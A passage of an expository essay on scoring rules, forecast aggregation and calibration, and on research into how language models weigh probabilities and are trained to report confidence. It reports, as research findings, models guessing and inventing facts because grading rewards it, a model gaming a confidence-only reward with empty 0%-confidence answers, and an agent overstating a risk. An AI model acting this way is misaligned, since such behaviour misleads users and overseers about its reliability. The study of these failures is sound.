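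Metaculus takes a middle course by dividing the prize pool in proportion to the square of each person's total score, which is measured relative to the other forecasters. People with negative totals get nothing. Metaculus' *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores* gives an example with $1,000 and 30 questions. An excellent forecaster earns 40 points per question, an equally good forecaster joins halfway through, and a third forecaster earns 10 points per question. They receive about $760, $190 and $50. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions. Someone whose total is close to zero still has a reason to gamble, because the prize grows with the square of the total and cannot fall below zero.

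### Weighting experts by their record

Engineers and risk analysts often need a small panel of experts to estimate quantities that nobody can measure soon. Roger Cooke's Classical Model weights each expert by their performance on questions from the same field whose answers the analyst already knows.

For each quantity, an expert states three values that she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of exceeding the truth. If she is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers will fall below her lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above her highest value. Her accuracy score is the probability that a calibrated expert would deviate from these percentages at least as much as she did. On ten questions, she might score 0.68 if one true answer falls outside her outer values, 0.10 if four do and 0.002 if six do. Narrower ranges also increase an expert's weight, but the weight depends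 mostly on accuracy because accuracy scores vary much more between experts.

*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) analyses 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 such studies. Far too many true answers lie near or beyond the experts' outer values, which is a sign of overconfidence. Each study used between 7 and 21 questions with known answers, most often ten. Nane and Cooke say that the test can detect only large differences with so few questions, though the differences usually are large. For example, an expert whose "90%" ranges contain the true answer only 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of missing at most one answer out of ten.

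Weighting also cannot remove errors that the experts share. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true answer fell within an expert's distribution, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. When most of the panel's estimates are too low on the same question, giving more weight to the best expert doesn't help much. Across the whole data set, Nane and Cooke find only a weak relation between experts' accuracy scores and the percentage errors of their estimates.

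Nane and Cooke's example of two weather forecasters shows where they disagree with Foster and Hart. Each forecaster makes 1,000 forecasts, spread evenly over ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days at every forecast probability below 50% and on 99% of the days at every one above it. The second has the lower Brier penalty, 0.18 compared with 0.34, although her stated probabilities poorly match the observed frequencies. Nane and Cooke therefore warn against judging experts by such scores. Foster and Hart would prefer the second forecaster, and relabelling her reports as 1% and 99% would cut her penalty to 0.02.

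The better choice depends on how many past forecasts are on record. With 1,000, the employer should hire the second forecaster and relabel her reports. With ten, he cannot estimate the labels, so he needs someone whose numbers he can use as they are.

### Pushing averages away from 50%

When many people forecast the same event, their average is often too close to 50%. Analysts correct this by extremising, which means moving the average towards 0% or 100%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

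t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This raises the odds to the power a. With a = 2.43, an average of 70% becomes 89%.

Suppose two forecasters both report 70%. The employer could have two quite different reasons to use a higher number.

Two experts who both give a 70% chance of rain may have different information. Suppose both started from even odds, and each then saw independent evidence that multiplied the odds of rain by 7/3. Each is right to say 70%, but someone who knew both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 7/3 twice and get 84%. If the experts had seen the same evidence, the combined probability would still be 70%.

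Or they may both have studied the same radar image and believe the chance is about 80%, but cautiously report 70% because of how they are paid. Then the right correction is from 70% to 80%, whether the employer asks two forecasters or twenty.

The employer can use each person's record to separate miscalibration in their reports from the effect of unshared information. If it rains on 70% of the days to which each person gives 70%, only unshared information can justify pushing the average toward 0% or 100%. If it rains on 80% of those days, the employer should change each person's 70% to 80% before averaging, and then push the average only as far as their unshared information warrants.

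Baron and colleagues' two reasons for making forecasts more extreme are slightly different. One is that forecasters stay closer to 50% because they know they lack some of the available information, which can be good calibration rather than a bias. The other is random error, which pulls the mean forecast towards 50%, as it does with dice reports, but doesn't move the median if errors are equally likely in both directions. Comparing how much the mean and the median each need to be adjusted therefore gives an idea of how much of the adjustment is due to random error.

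They tried this on 80 questions with two possible answers from the first year of a forecasting tournament with about 2,000 participants.

| Forecasters | Average used | Best value of a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

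The median still needs adjustment, but less than the mean does, as one would expect if noise matters. Experts' probabilities need less adjustment than other people's, which fits the idea that experts are missing less information.

Baron and colleagues chose each a to minimise the error on the same questions they used to evaluate it, so the improvements are somewhat overstated. The values of a are also less certain than they look. Leaving out one question at a time changed the experts' value of 2.43 by about 0.05, which, with this many questions, implies a standard error of nearly 0.5.

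*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) takes a value of a, up to 1.73, from a theoretical result by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden instead of fitting it. On 899 Metaculus questions, this lowered the squared error from 0.116 to 0.111. Pushing the averages away from 36%, the share of these questions that resolved as yes, instead of 50% lowered it to 0.106. The starting point can change the direction of the push. For example, an average of 45% becomes 41% when pushed away from 50%, but 52% when pushed away from 36%. Sevilla notes that he knew the 36% only in hindsight, although the share seemed fairly stable over time.

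No single value of a suits every panel. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) shows that the best push depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl and Grushka-Cockayne, 2017) finds that the average sometimes needs to move towards 50% instead. Contests discourage people from sharing information, which calls for a larger push, but they also reward exaggeration, which may already have made the forecasts more extreme.

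### Limits of a track record

A reliable map from reported probabilities to true frequencies needs many resolved questions at each reported probability. If events forecast at 70% actually happen 80% of the time, the frequency observed over 100 such forecasts has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 forecasts. An employer with fewer forecasts can group similar reports or fit a smooth curve, but both methods rely on the forecaster treating neighbouring probabilities alike.

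Probabilities of rare events are much harder to recalibrate. If an engineer gives each of 100 components a 1% chance of failing and none fails, the true chance could still be as high as 3%. It takes about 800 such forecasts to distinguish a true frequency of 1% from one of 2% reasonably reliably. Extending a recalibration map from common events to rare ones therefore means guessing its shape where there is the least data.

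The map also stops working when the incentives change. Suppose the forecaster's beliefs are accurate but she shades her reports under the quadratic rule, so the employer has learned to read 70% as 80% and 80% as about 90%. He then switches to a method that makes her report her belief. When she believes 80%, she now reports 80%, and his old map changes it to about 90%. He has to start a new record whenever he changes how he pays her.

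New kinds of question cause the same trouble, and so does an update to an AI system whose record the employer has been using. The running frequency adjusts slowly. If it rained on 80% of 200 days with a report of 70%, and the frequency then falls to 60%, the correction still gives 76% after another 50 such days. Foster and Hart's guarantee still holds, because it compares the correction with the best single label for the whole period. When the frequency changes partway through, that label is wrong both before and after the change.

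## Whether language models distort probabilities when they choose

An update to an AI system can make its forecasting record useless, so its operator would like to know in advance how the system turns a belief into a number. Decision weights are a large part of the answer for a person, because she chooses her report with the payments in mind. Whether they matter for a language model depends on how the scoring rule reaches it:

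- Training may use the score as a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that answers with a higher average score become more likely. The average counts each outcome as often as it occurs, so decision weights don't come into it, whatever the model would choose if someone offered it a gamble.
- The prompt may describe the rule, for instance by listing the points that each report earns. The model can then pick its number in light of the payments, as the forecaster does, and any decision weights in its choices affect the report directly.
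- The model may get no rule at all. This is what happens when someone simply asks how confident it is.

The AI agent that reported 14% for a 2% risk of destroying records was paid on the same schedule as the forecaster. If nobody scores an agent's number, it has no payments to hedge between, so such a report needs another explanation. The agent may have misjudged the risk, copied how people write about such risks, or learned in training that cautious answers please users.

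Experiments on how models choose between gambles therefore bear mainly on the case where the rule is in the prompt.

### Fitting prospect theory to a model's choices

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, offered seven models 35 pairs of lotteries that economists had designed to measure prospect theory's parameters in people. They presented each pair to each model 256 times. In one series, the safer lottery pays $40 with a 30% chance and $10 otherwise. The riskier one pays $5 with a 90% chance and a larger prize otherwise, and this prize rises from $68 to $1,700 over the series. Someone who maximises expected payment switches to the riskier lottery when the prize reaches $150.

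The fitted weighting function has Tversky and Kahneman's form, and its shape depends on a parameter γ. If γ is 1, weights equal probabilities. Values below 1 produce the inverted S typical of people, and values well above 1 give small probabilities almost no weight. The two columns of weights below are calculated from the published values of γ. The error is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of safe choices.

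| Model | γ | Weight of a 10% chance | Weight of a 75% chance | Error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.65 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 2.89 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
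| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Taken at face value, these curves would require very different corrections. With linear utility and the quadratic rule, Gemini-2.5-Flash would report a belief of 75% as 69%, while Qwen2.5-7B would report it as 50% because 75% lies within its flat region.

There are several reasons not to take the fitted weighting functions at face value. Wang, Lin and colleagues call a fit unreliable if its error exceeds 0.20 or its R² is below 0.10, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B fail both tests. R² measures how much better the theory predicts the choices than a coin toss would. It is low for every model, but a low value doesn't always mean that the theory is wrong. If a model took the safer lottery 70% of the time in every pair, a theory that predicted this share exactly would have an R² of only 0.12. Qwen2.5-7B may be such a case, since the theory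 predicts its choice shares to within 5 points on average. Its choices are mostly noise, so even a weighting function that describes them well is little help in predicting any single choice.

The fitted formula also has no separate parameter for noise. With linear utility, it implies that when one lottery's expected payment is $5 higher than the other's, a model chooses it 99% of the time. A model that usually maximises expected payment but errs in more than 1% of such choices will therefore appear to have curved utility, and the estimate of γ may shift to compensate. The published confidence intervals are narrow, but they don't reflect this problem because they come from choices simulated on the assumption that the fitted theory is correct.

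Wang, Lin and colleagues told the five open models to answer without reasoning, and allowed GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash to reason but not to calculate expected values. They wanted quick, intuitive answers like those of people in economic experiments. An operator who asks an agent about a risky database change would normally let it reason, so these estimates may not apply in that case.

### Verbal odds

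The same study also tested chances described in words. Wang, Lin and colleagues had each model choose between a known chance of winning $100 and, for example, a "likely" win of $100. They found the known chance at which the model chose each option half the time, and treated that chance as the phrase's equivalent for the model. For "likely", it was 65% for Qwen2.5-32B, 42% for Llama-3.1-8B and less than 5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

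They interpret these values as the models' understanding of the phrases, but the procedure measures a matching probability, which a dislike of vague odds would lower even if the model understood the phrase as people do. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash usually chose a known 5% chance over a "possible" win, which looks more like avoidance of vague odds than a belief that possible things almost never happen.

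They then repeated the lottery experiment on the five open models with phrases in place of numbers. When both lotteries used phrases, γ rose from 0.75 to 1.48 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.58 to 1.33 for Mistral-7B and from 0.90 to 1.74 for Qwen2.5-14B, so all three curves changed from an inverted S to an S. For Qwen2.5-32B, γ fell from 0.87 to 0.66.

This shows that wording affects the estimates, but the phrases were not exact substitutes for the numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, "likely" replaced 30% and "almost certain" replaced 70%. The model's own values for these phrases were 42% and 88%, which the analysis scaled down to sum to 100%. A lottery that can pay only one prize cannot be both likely to pay $40 and almost certain to pay $10, so some of the change in γ may come from confusing prompts.

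### Reasoning models and the trouble with a perfect fit

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States. They used only three basic pairs of gambles but varied the order of the options, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. Some versions replaced the odds with a list of past payoffs, such as fifteen of $100 and five of $0.

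The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, mostly chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of between 0.86 and 1 with those of a perfect maximiser of expected payoff. For conversational models the correlation was below 0.5, and their choices depended heavily on which option came first. For humans it was 0.14, probably because the gambles were chosen to bring out human departures from expected payoff.

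Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory with separate parameters for how consistently each model chooses. Here γ has the same meaning as before, and the fit is the correlation between predicted and actual choice rates.

| | γ, stated odds | Fit | γ, past payoffs | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
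| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Humans | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.53 |

When GPT-5.1 sees the odds, its γ in the first row is close to the human value, but this doesn't show that its weighting function is nearly human. GPT-5.1 almost always chose the higher expected payoff, and the humans didn't. When a model makes nearly the same choice every time and there are only three pairs of gambles, many curves predict its choices equally well, and the fitting procedure returns only one of them. Olmo-3-32B-Think, an open reasoning model, has a γ of 1.16 with stated odds, which bends the curve the other way, and its fit is also 1.00.

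The human estimates also depend on the version of the theory used. When losses are treated differently, the same human choices give a γ of 0.13 instead of 0.79. For this reason, Ge and colleagues warn readers to treat the parameters as a rough description.

The two studies reach opposite results for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Wang, Lin and colleagues estimate a γ of 3.65, which gives small probabilities almost no weight. Ge and colleagues estimate 0.75 with stated odds, which gives small probabilities too much weight. The studies differ in their gambles, prompts and treatment of noise, any of which could explain the disagreement. An operator who wanted to correct this model's reports wouldn't know which way to adjust them.

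*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026) finds a much better fit on a simpler task, in which models choose between a gamble and a sure amount. Prospect theory fit the choices of eight of the nine models better than the other theories did, with an R² of up to 0.81, and no theory fit Llama-4-Maverick well. When both options had the same expected value, most models took the gamble only 11% to 38% of the time. This preference for the sure amount could come from curved utility or from decision weights, so it is not evidence for a particular weighting function.

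In the same study, the models' estimated loss aversion λ ranges from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 for people. A model with a λ of about 1 that responded to Offerman and Palley's adjusted rule would therefore exaggerate its reports considerably.

### Stories and textbook problems

Framing a choice as a gain or a loss can also change a model's choices, but the effect depends on the scenario. According to prospect theory, people take more risks when they face losses. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models (GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning) scenarios with a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option, all with the same expected value.

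In a story about a championship game, the models chose the riskiest option 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% of the time when the game was tied. The pattern reversed in a story about changing careers, where the models chose the safe option 87% of the time for losses and 42% of the time for gains. A story about a business merger produced almost no difference. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in purely mathematical form, the effect disappeared.

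He concludes that models absorb human biases along with human language. A simpler explanation may be that the model responded to what the championship story implies about winning, which the listed payoffs leave out. The losing team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, so its coach should gamble, because losing by a little more makes no difference. Either way, the experiment varies the story and keeps the probabilities fixed, so it tests framing rather than the shape of a weighting function. Its finding that the surrounding story can matter more than the numbers is useful to anyone who wants to put a scoring rule in a prompt.

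Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve models sixteen classic questions from psychology, 100 times each. One question, based on a pair of problems by Kahneman and Tversky, directly tests probability weighting. In the original problems, people choose between a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 5, and then between a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 5. Most people gamble on the gain but accept the small certain loss, which suggests that they give the tiny probability too much weight both times.

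None of the four largest models ever showed the human pattern. GPT-4's answers were consistent with expected utility 92% of the time, Llama 3 70B's were 28% of the time, and those from Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro never were. By contrast, all four models avoided unknown odds every time they answered a question based on Ellsberg's urns.

If models are averse to unknown odds, the known-odds correction can't remove that aversion from their reports. But Ellsberg's problem is famous, so the models tested may be repeating the answer that textbooks say people give. They also date from 2022 to 2024, and newer reasoning models may answer differently.

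### Do more capable models approach expected utility?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, and fitted a utility to each outcome. They then compared the value that models placed on a lottery with its expected utility. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable, and their preferences also became more consistent with one another.

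If this held generally, an operator could expect decision weights to fade as models improve, and a proper scoring rule in the prompt would work for a capable model once its utility was known. Experiments on gambles support this only partially. Ge and colleagues find that larger open models usually come closer to maximising expected payoff than smaller ones, but that training in mathematical reasoning matters more than size. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, comes close to maximising expected payoff, while the conversational model of the same size does not.

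Bini and colleagues find the opposite trend for preferences. Large models were 33 percentage points less likely than small ones of the same generation to answer questions about preferences in line with expected utility. On questions about beliefs, such as whether a small sample is as reliable as a large one, large models were 24 points more likely to give the rational answer. So models may get better at working out probabilities while their choices among gambles become less rational. The comparison treats GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published the size of either.

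Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that prospect theory fits larger models better, but their estimates don't show a steady trend. The theory fits Qwen2.5-14B worse than it fits either the 7B or the 32B version.

A consistent set of utilities is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If a model tends to pick whichever option comes first, averaging its answers over both orders can give a consistent ranking even though its choices contradict each other. A small average gap between a lottery's value and its expected utility also doesn't rule out large distortions of small probabilities. With the Prelec weights, a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.50, but a 1% chance gets a weight seven times its probability. Safety questions are often about probabilities of 1% or less, but the lotteries that Wang, Lin and colleagues used contain none below 10%.

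Reasoning models may also treat a choice between numerical gambles as an arithmetic exercise, but telling them how to solve it doesn't reliably help. Bini and colleagues found that asking models to act as rational investors who use expected utility increased rational answers to preference questions by only 4 points. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no improvement. When they instead added a summary of prospect theory and told the models to avoid the mistakes it describes, rational answers on three questions about prospect theory fell by 29 points.

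### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

A model's verbalised confidence and its internal probabilities are both signals of how sure it is of an answer. Before it writes each word or letter, the model calculates a probability for every possible continuation, so on a multiple-choice question an investigator can read off the probability of each option's letter. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that, for models trained on human feedback, verbalised confidence was often better calibrated than these internal probabilities.

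A model's verbalised confidence and its internal probabilities may each differ from the belief on which it acts. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) adapts an experiment in which rats chose between two ports and could then wait for a reward or give up. The model first answers a question, and the experimenters record both signals. It then decides whether to give the answer to an imaginary user or say that it doesn't know. The experimenters can then test whether each signal better predicts that the answer is correct or that the model stands by it. According to the title, reported confidence is more closely related to the decision to stand by the answer. If so, a stated 90% is partly a forecast of what the model will do next, and it can predict that well even if it poorly predicts whether the answer is right.

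Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point, "ABSTAIN" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, which ranged from 0.1 to 100. A model that maximises expected points should answer only when it is at least 91% sure if the penalty is 10, and at least 99% sure if the penalty is 100.

The models' stated confidence and their decisions to answer hardly changed with the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 stated an average confidence of 76% when the penalty was 10 or more. Its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence and the penalty only 12% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, and its decisions were consistent 40% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence to decide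 whether to abstain made almost no difference.

Decision weights probably don't explain this. To answer at 76% confidence with a penalty of 10, a model that values points linearly would have to give its chance of being right a weight of at least 0.91. With a penalty of 100, the weight would have to be at least 0.99. A weighting function that turns 76% into near certainty would look nothing like the curves that economists fit to people. It is more likely that the models mostly didn't take the penalty into account, or that their stated confidence doesn't determine whether they answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unstated belief might fit the decisions better.

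They also decided for each model when it should answer, by applying the correct threshold to its stated confidence. With penalties of 10 or more, this raised DeepSeek's average score on the hard questions from −0.61 to −0.03, mostly because it answered less often. On this scale, a right answer is worth 1 point more than a wrong one. They conclude that the stated confidence contains useful information that the models fail to use. But a model that never answered would have scored 0, so at these penalties the information wasn't good enough to make answering worthwhile.

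### Paying for the number itself

The penalties in that experiment depended on the answer, not on the stated confidence, so raising them gave a model no incentive to change that confidence. To test whether a scoring rule in the prompt changes the confidence a model reports, an investigator has to make the points depend on the reported confidence.

The investigator can first check whether the model responds to such points at all. To do this, the investigator tells it that an event has a known chance of 75% and describes the linear rule, under which the best report is 100%, with or without Prelec weights. If the model still says 75%, it is probably just answering the question, as most of Healy's participants seem to have done. In that case, its answers under the quadratic rule are not evidence about decision weights.

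If the model does exaggerate under the linear rule, its report under the quadratic rule can help show whether it distorts probabilities. With linear utility, a report of 64% would fit the Prelec weights and one of 75% would fit expected payment. However, the model may recognise the quadratic rule and recall that honest reporting is best under it. Sonnemans and Offerman's design with coins reduces this risk by offering pairs of payments without showing the reports they stand for. The investigator should also shuffle the pairs, because conversational models respond strongly to the order of options.

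None of these experiments has shown a stable weighting function for any language model. That would require a curve that predicts the model's choices well, differs clearly from other curves that might predict them, and stays the same when the wording and the gambles change. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes closest, with a γ between 0.81 and 0.89 in both studies that include it, whether the prompt stated the odds or listed past payoffs. But the fit ranges from good to poor, and GPT-5.1 also got a γ of 0.81 although it behaved almost exactly like a maximiser of expected payoff. A value near 0.8 may therefore reflect the gambles and the fitting method more than the model.

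An operator should not correct a model's reports with a human weighting function. If a model believes 64% and reports 64%, applying the inverse of the Prelec function would change the number to 75%, adding an error of 11 points. The better evidence on reasoning models suggests that they choose between simple gambles with stated odds much as someone maximising expected payment would. This evidence doesn't show how they arrive at a confidence when nobody states the odds or pays for the answer.

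## Training language models to report probabilities with scoring rules

When nobody pays a model for its stated confidence, the number depends largely on how developers trained the model. They can tie it to outcomes by using a scoring rule as the reward in training. One round works like this:

1. The model answers a question and states a probability that its answer is right.
2. A program compares the answer with the known solution.
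3. The scoring rule turns the stated probability and the result into a reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Developers can train forecasts in the same way, with the event's outcome in place of the known solution.

### What a proper rule favours in training

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions that look equally hard to it and gets 750 right. Under the quadratic rule, its average reward is 0.813 if it states 75% every time and 0.800 if it states 64%. The training algorithm therefore makes the model more likely to state 75%. This happens even if the model follows the Prelec weights and would state 64% if a prompt described the payments, because the algorithm compares only the rewards.

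More generally, if a fraction p of the answers are right, a report's average score equals the payment that a risk-neutral forecaster who believes p would expect from the same report. Under a proper rule, the best report is therefore p. Here p is a frequency in the training data, not a belief, so this training pushes the model towards calibrated reports whether or not they match anything the model believes.

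The argument assumes enough data. An honest 75% beats a report of 70% by only 0.0025 per question on average, and the difference varies by much more than that from question to question. The honest report leads by two standard errors only after about 1,200 questions. The model also has to try different probabilities, since the algorithm can compare only responses that the model produces.

It also assumes that the program checks outcomes correctly. If a model is right 90% of the time and the program rejects one right answer in ten, the model scores best by reporting 81%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers because a program can check those almost perfectly.

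Finally, the training has to maximise the average score itself.

### Training on a curved function of the score

An engineer who wants to avoid very bad scores might take the logarithm of each quadratic score and maximise the average of the logarithms. For answers that are right 75% of the time, this changes the best report:

| Report | Score if right / wrong | Average score | Average logarithm |
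|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.750 / 0.750 | 0.750 | −0.288 |
| 66% | 0.884 / 0.564 | 0.804 | −0.235 |
| 75% | 0.938 / 0.438 | 0.813 | −0.255 |

The model learns to state 66%, as a person with logarithmic utility would. If the engineer instead maximised the certainty equivalent that Liu and Saona use for their risk-averse agent, with θ = 2, the model would learn to state 64%. Squaring each score has the opposite effect and makes 100% the best report.

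Taking the logarithm of the scores distorts reports only when it happens before averaging. Taking the logarithm of the average score does not change which report scores best, because whatever raises the average also raises its logarithm.

### Dividing rewards by their spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, introduces its own distortion. It has the model answer the same question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this division makes models extremely overconfident when they predict chance events.

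Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains two responses, one reporting 60% and the other 80%. Under the logarithmic rule, the 80% report scores 0.288 more than the 60% report if the event happens and 0.693 less if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain is 0.201 and the loss is 0.208. These nearly cancel because the true probability is halfway between the two reports.

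Dividing by the spread always gives the better response +1 and the worse one −1. The higher report therefore gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4. The size of the loss no longer matters, only how often it occurs. In larger groups with similar reports, the division has nearly the same effect, and reports keep rising as long as the event is more likely than not, as they do under the linear rule. In the example, the division is equivalent to giving the event a weight of 85% instead of 70%, so the algorithm applies an optimistic decision weight even if the model has none.

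Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on a toy model that involved no language. They put 10,000 questions into 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes", and let the model choose among 99 reports from 1% to 99%. Under GRPO, the model learned to report 99% for every category with a chance above 50% and 1% for every other category.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene in a real biological experiment would strongly affect a certain pattern of activity in other genes. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies after sorting the reports into ten bins. PPO and RLOO are two other training algorithms.

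| Algorithm | Calibration error, toy model (points) | Calibration error, gene experiment (points) | Accuracy, gene experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 23.9 | 29.2 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.2 | 3.6 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.2 | 4.0 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.5 | 3.8 | 67% |

Leaving out the division or using one of the other algorithms fixes the problem. Accuracy is almost the same in all four rows, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would miss the problem.

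In this experiment, all the responses in a group were scored against the same outcome. When a model answers questions, some responses in a group may be right and others wrong, so the bias could be larger or smaller. Damani and colleagues left out the division anyway.

### Objectives borrowed from prospect theory

Some training objectives take their form from prospect theory. The best known is KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. KTO trains a model on responses that people have marked as good or bad. For each response, it compares the probability that the model would write that text with the probability that an earlier version of the model would. It then measures the result against a reference point and passes it through a curve that flattens for large gains and losses. Developers can also give bad responses more weight than good ones,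 which resembles loss aversion.

KTO leaves out prospect theory's weighting function, and the probabilities in its formula are of the model writing a given text, not of rain or a right answer. Being named after Kahneman and Tversky is therefore no reason to expect a model trained with it to report 64% when it believes 75%. There is also no reason to expect the model to be calibrated, because the objective never compares a stated probability with an outcome. If people mark confident answers as good, the model will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. The same applies to any successor that changes only the value curve or the reference point. However, passing a scoring rule's scores through such a curve would shift the best report, as the logarithm did.

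### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models do not score confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models invent facts. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

In their account, such errors begin when a model learns from text in which some facts follow no pattern, and they persist because of how developers grade models afterwards. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Even a random guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that grade this way, including GPQA, SWE-bench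 and Humanity's Last Exam.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others right. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and scores 70 on average, but gives 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few special tests for invented facts won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already compete on.

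Their alternative states a confidence threshold t and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75%, 9 points for 90% and 99 points for 99%. With a threshold of 75%, the model that guesses falls from 70 points to −20, and the model that admits ignorance keeps its 60.

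Stating the penalty in a prompt may not be enough, because the models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested hardly responded to it. The scheme is more likely to work if developers use it to train and select models.

A single threshold also shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging over thresholds produces a proper scoring rule. The model states a confidence c, and the grader then draws a threshold t at random and counts the answer only if c is above t. Each threshold corresponds to a row in Karni's list. If every threshold is equally likely, a right answer earns c on average and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c), which is negative. If low thresholds are more likely, in proportion to 1 − t, the averages become 1 − (1 − c)² for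 a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. This is the quadratic rule with 1 subtracted whenever the answer is wrong, and Damani and colleagues had already used it as a training reward.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Unlike a weather forecaster, a model that reports confidence in its own answer can change the outcome it is forecasting. If the reward scores only the stated confidence, the easiest way to get a perfect score is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0%. Damani and colleagues tried such a reward on a model they had already trained to answer well. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

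*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by separating the two steps. The model first writes its answer, and training then adjusts only how it states its confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10. The reward is the logarithmic score, limited so that the penalty for a wrong answer at full confidence is finite. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, training reduced the calibration error of Llama-3-8B from 34.6 points to 2.3, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The chance that a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 59% to 86%. Calibration error fell less for other models, from 36 to 13 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 32 to 9 for Gemma-2-9B.

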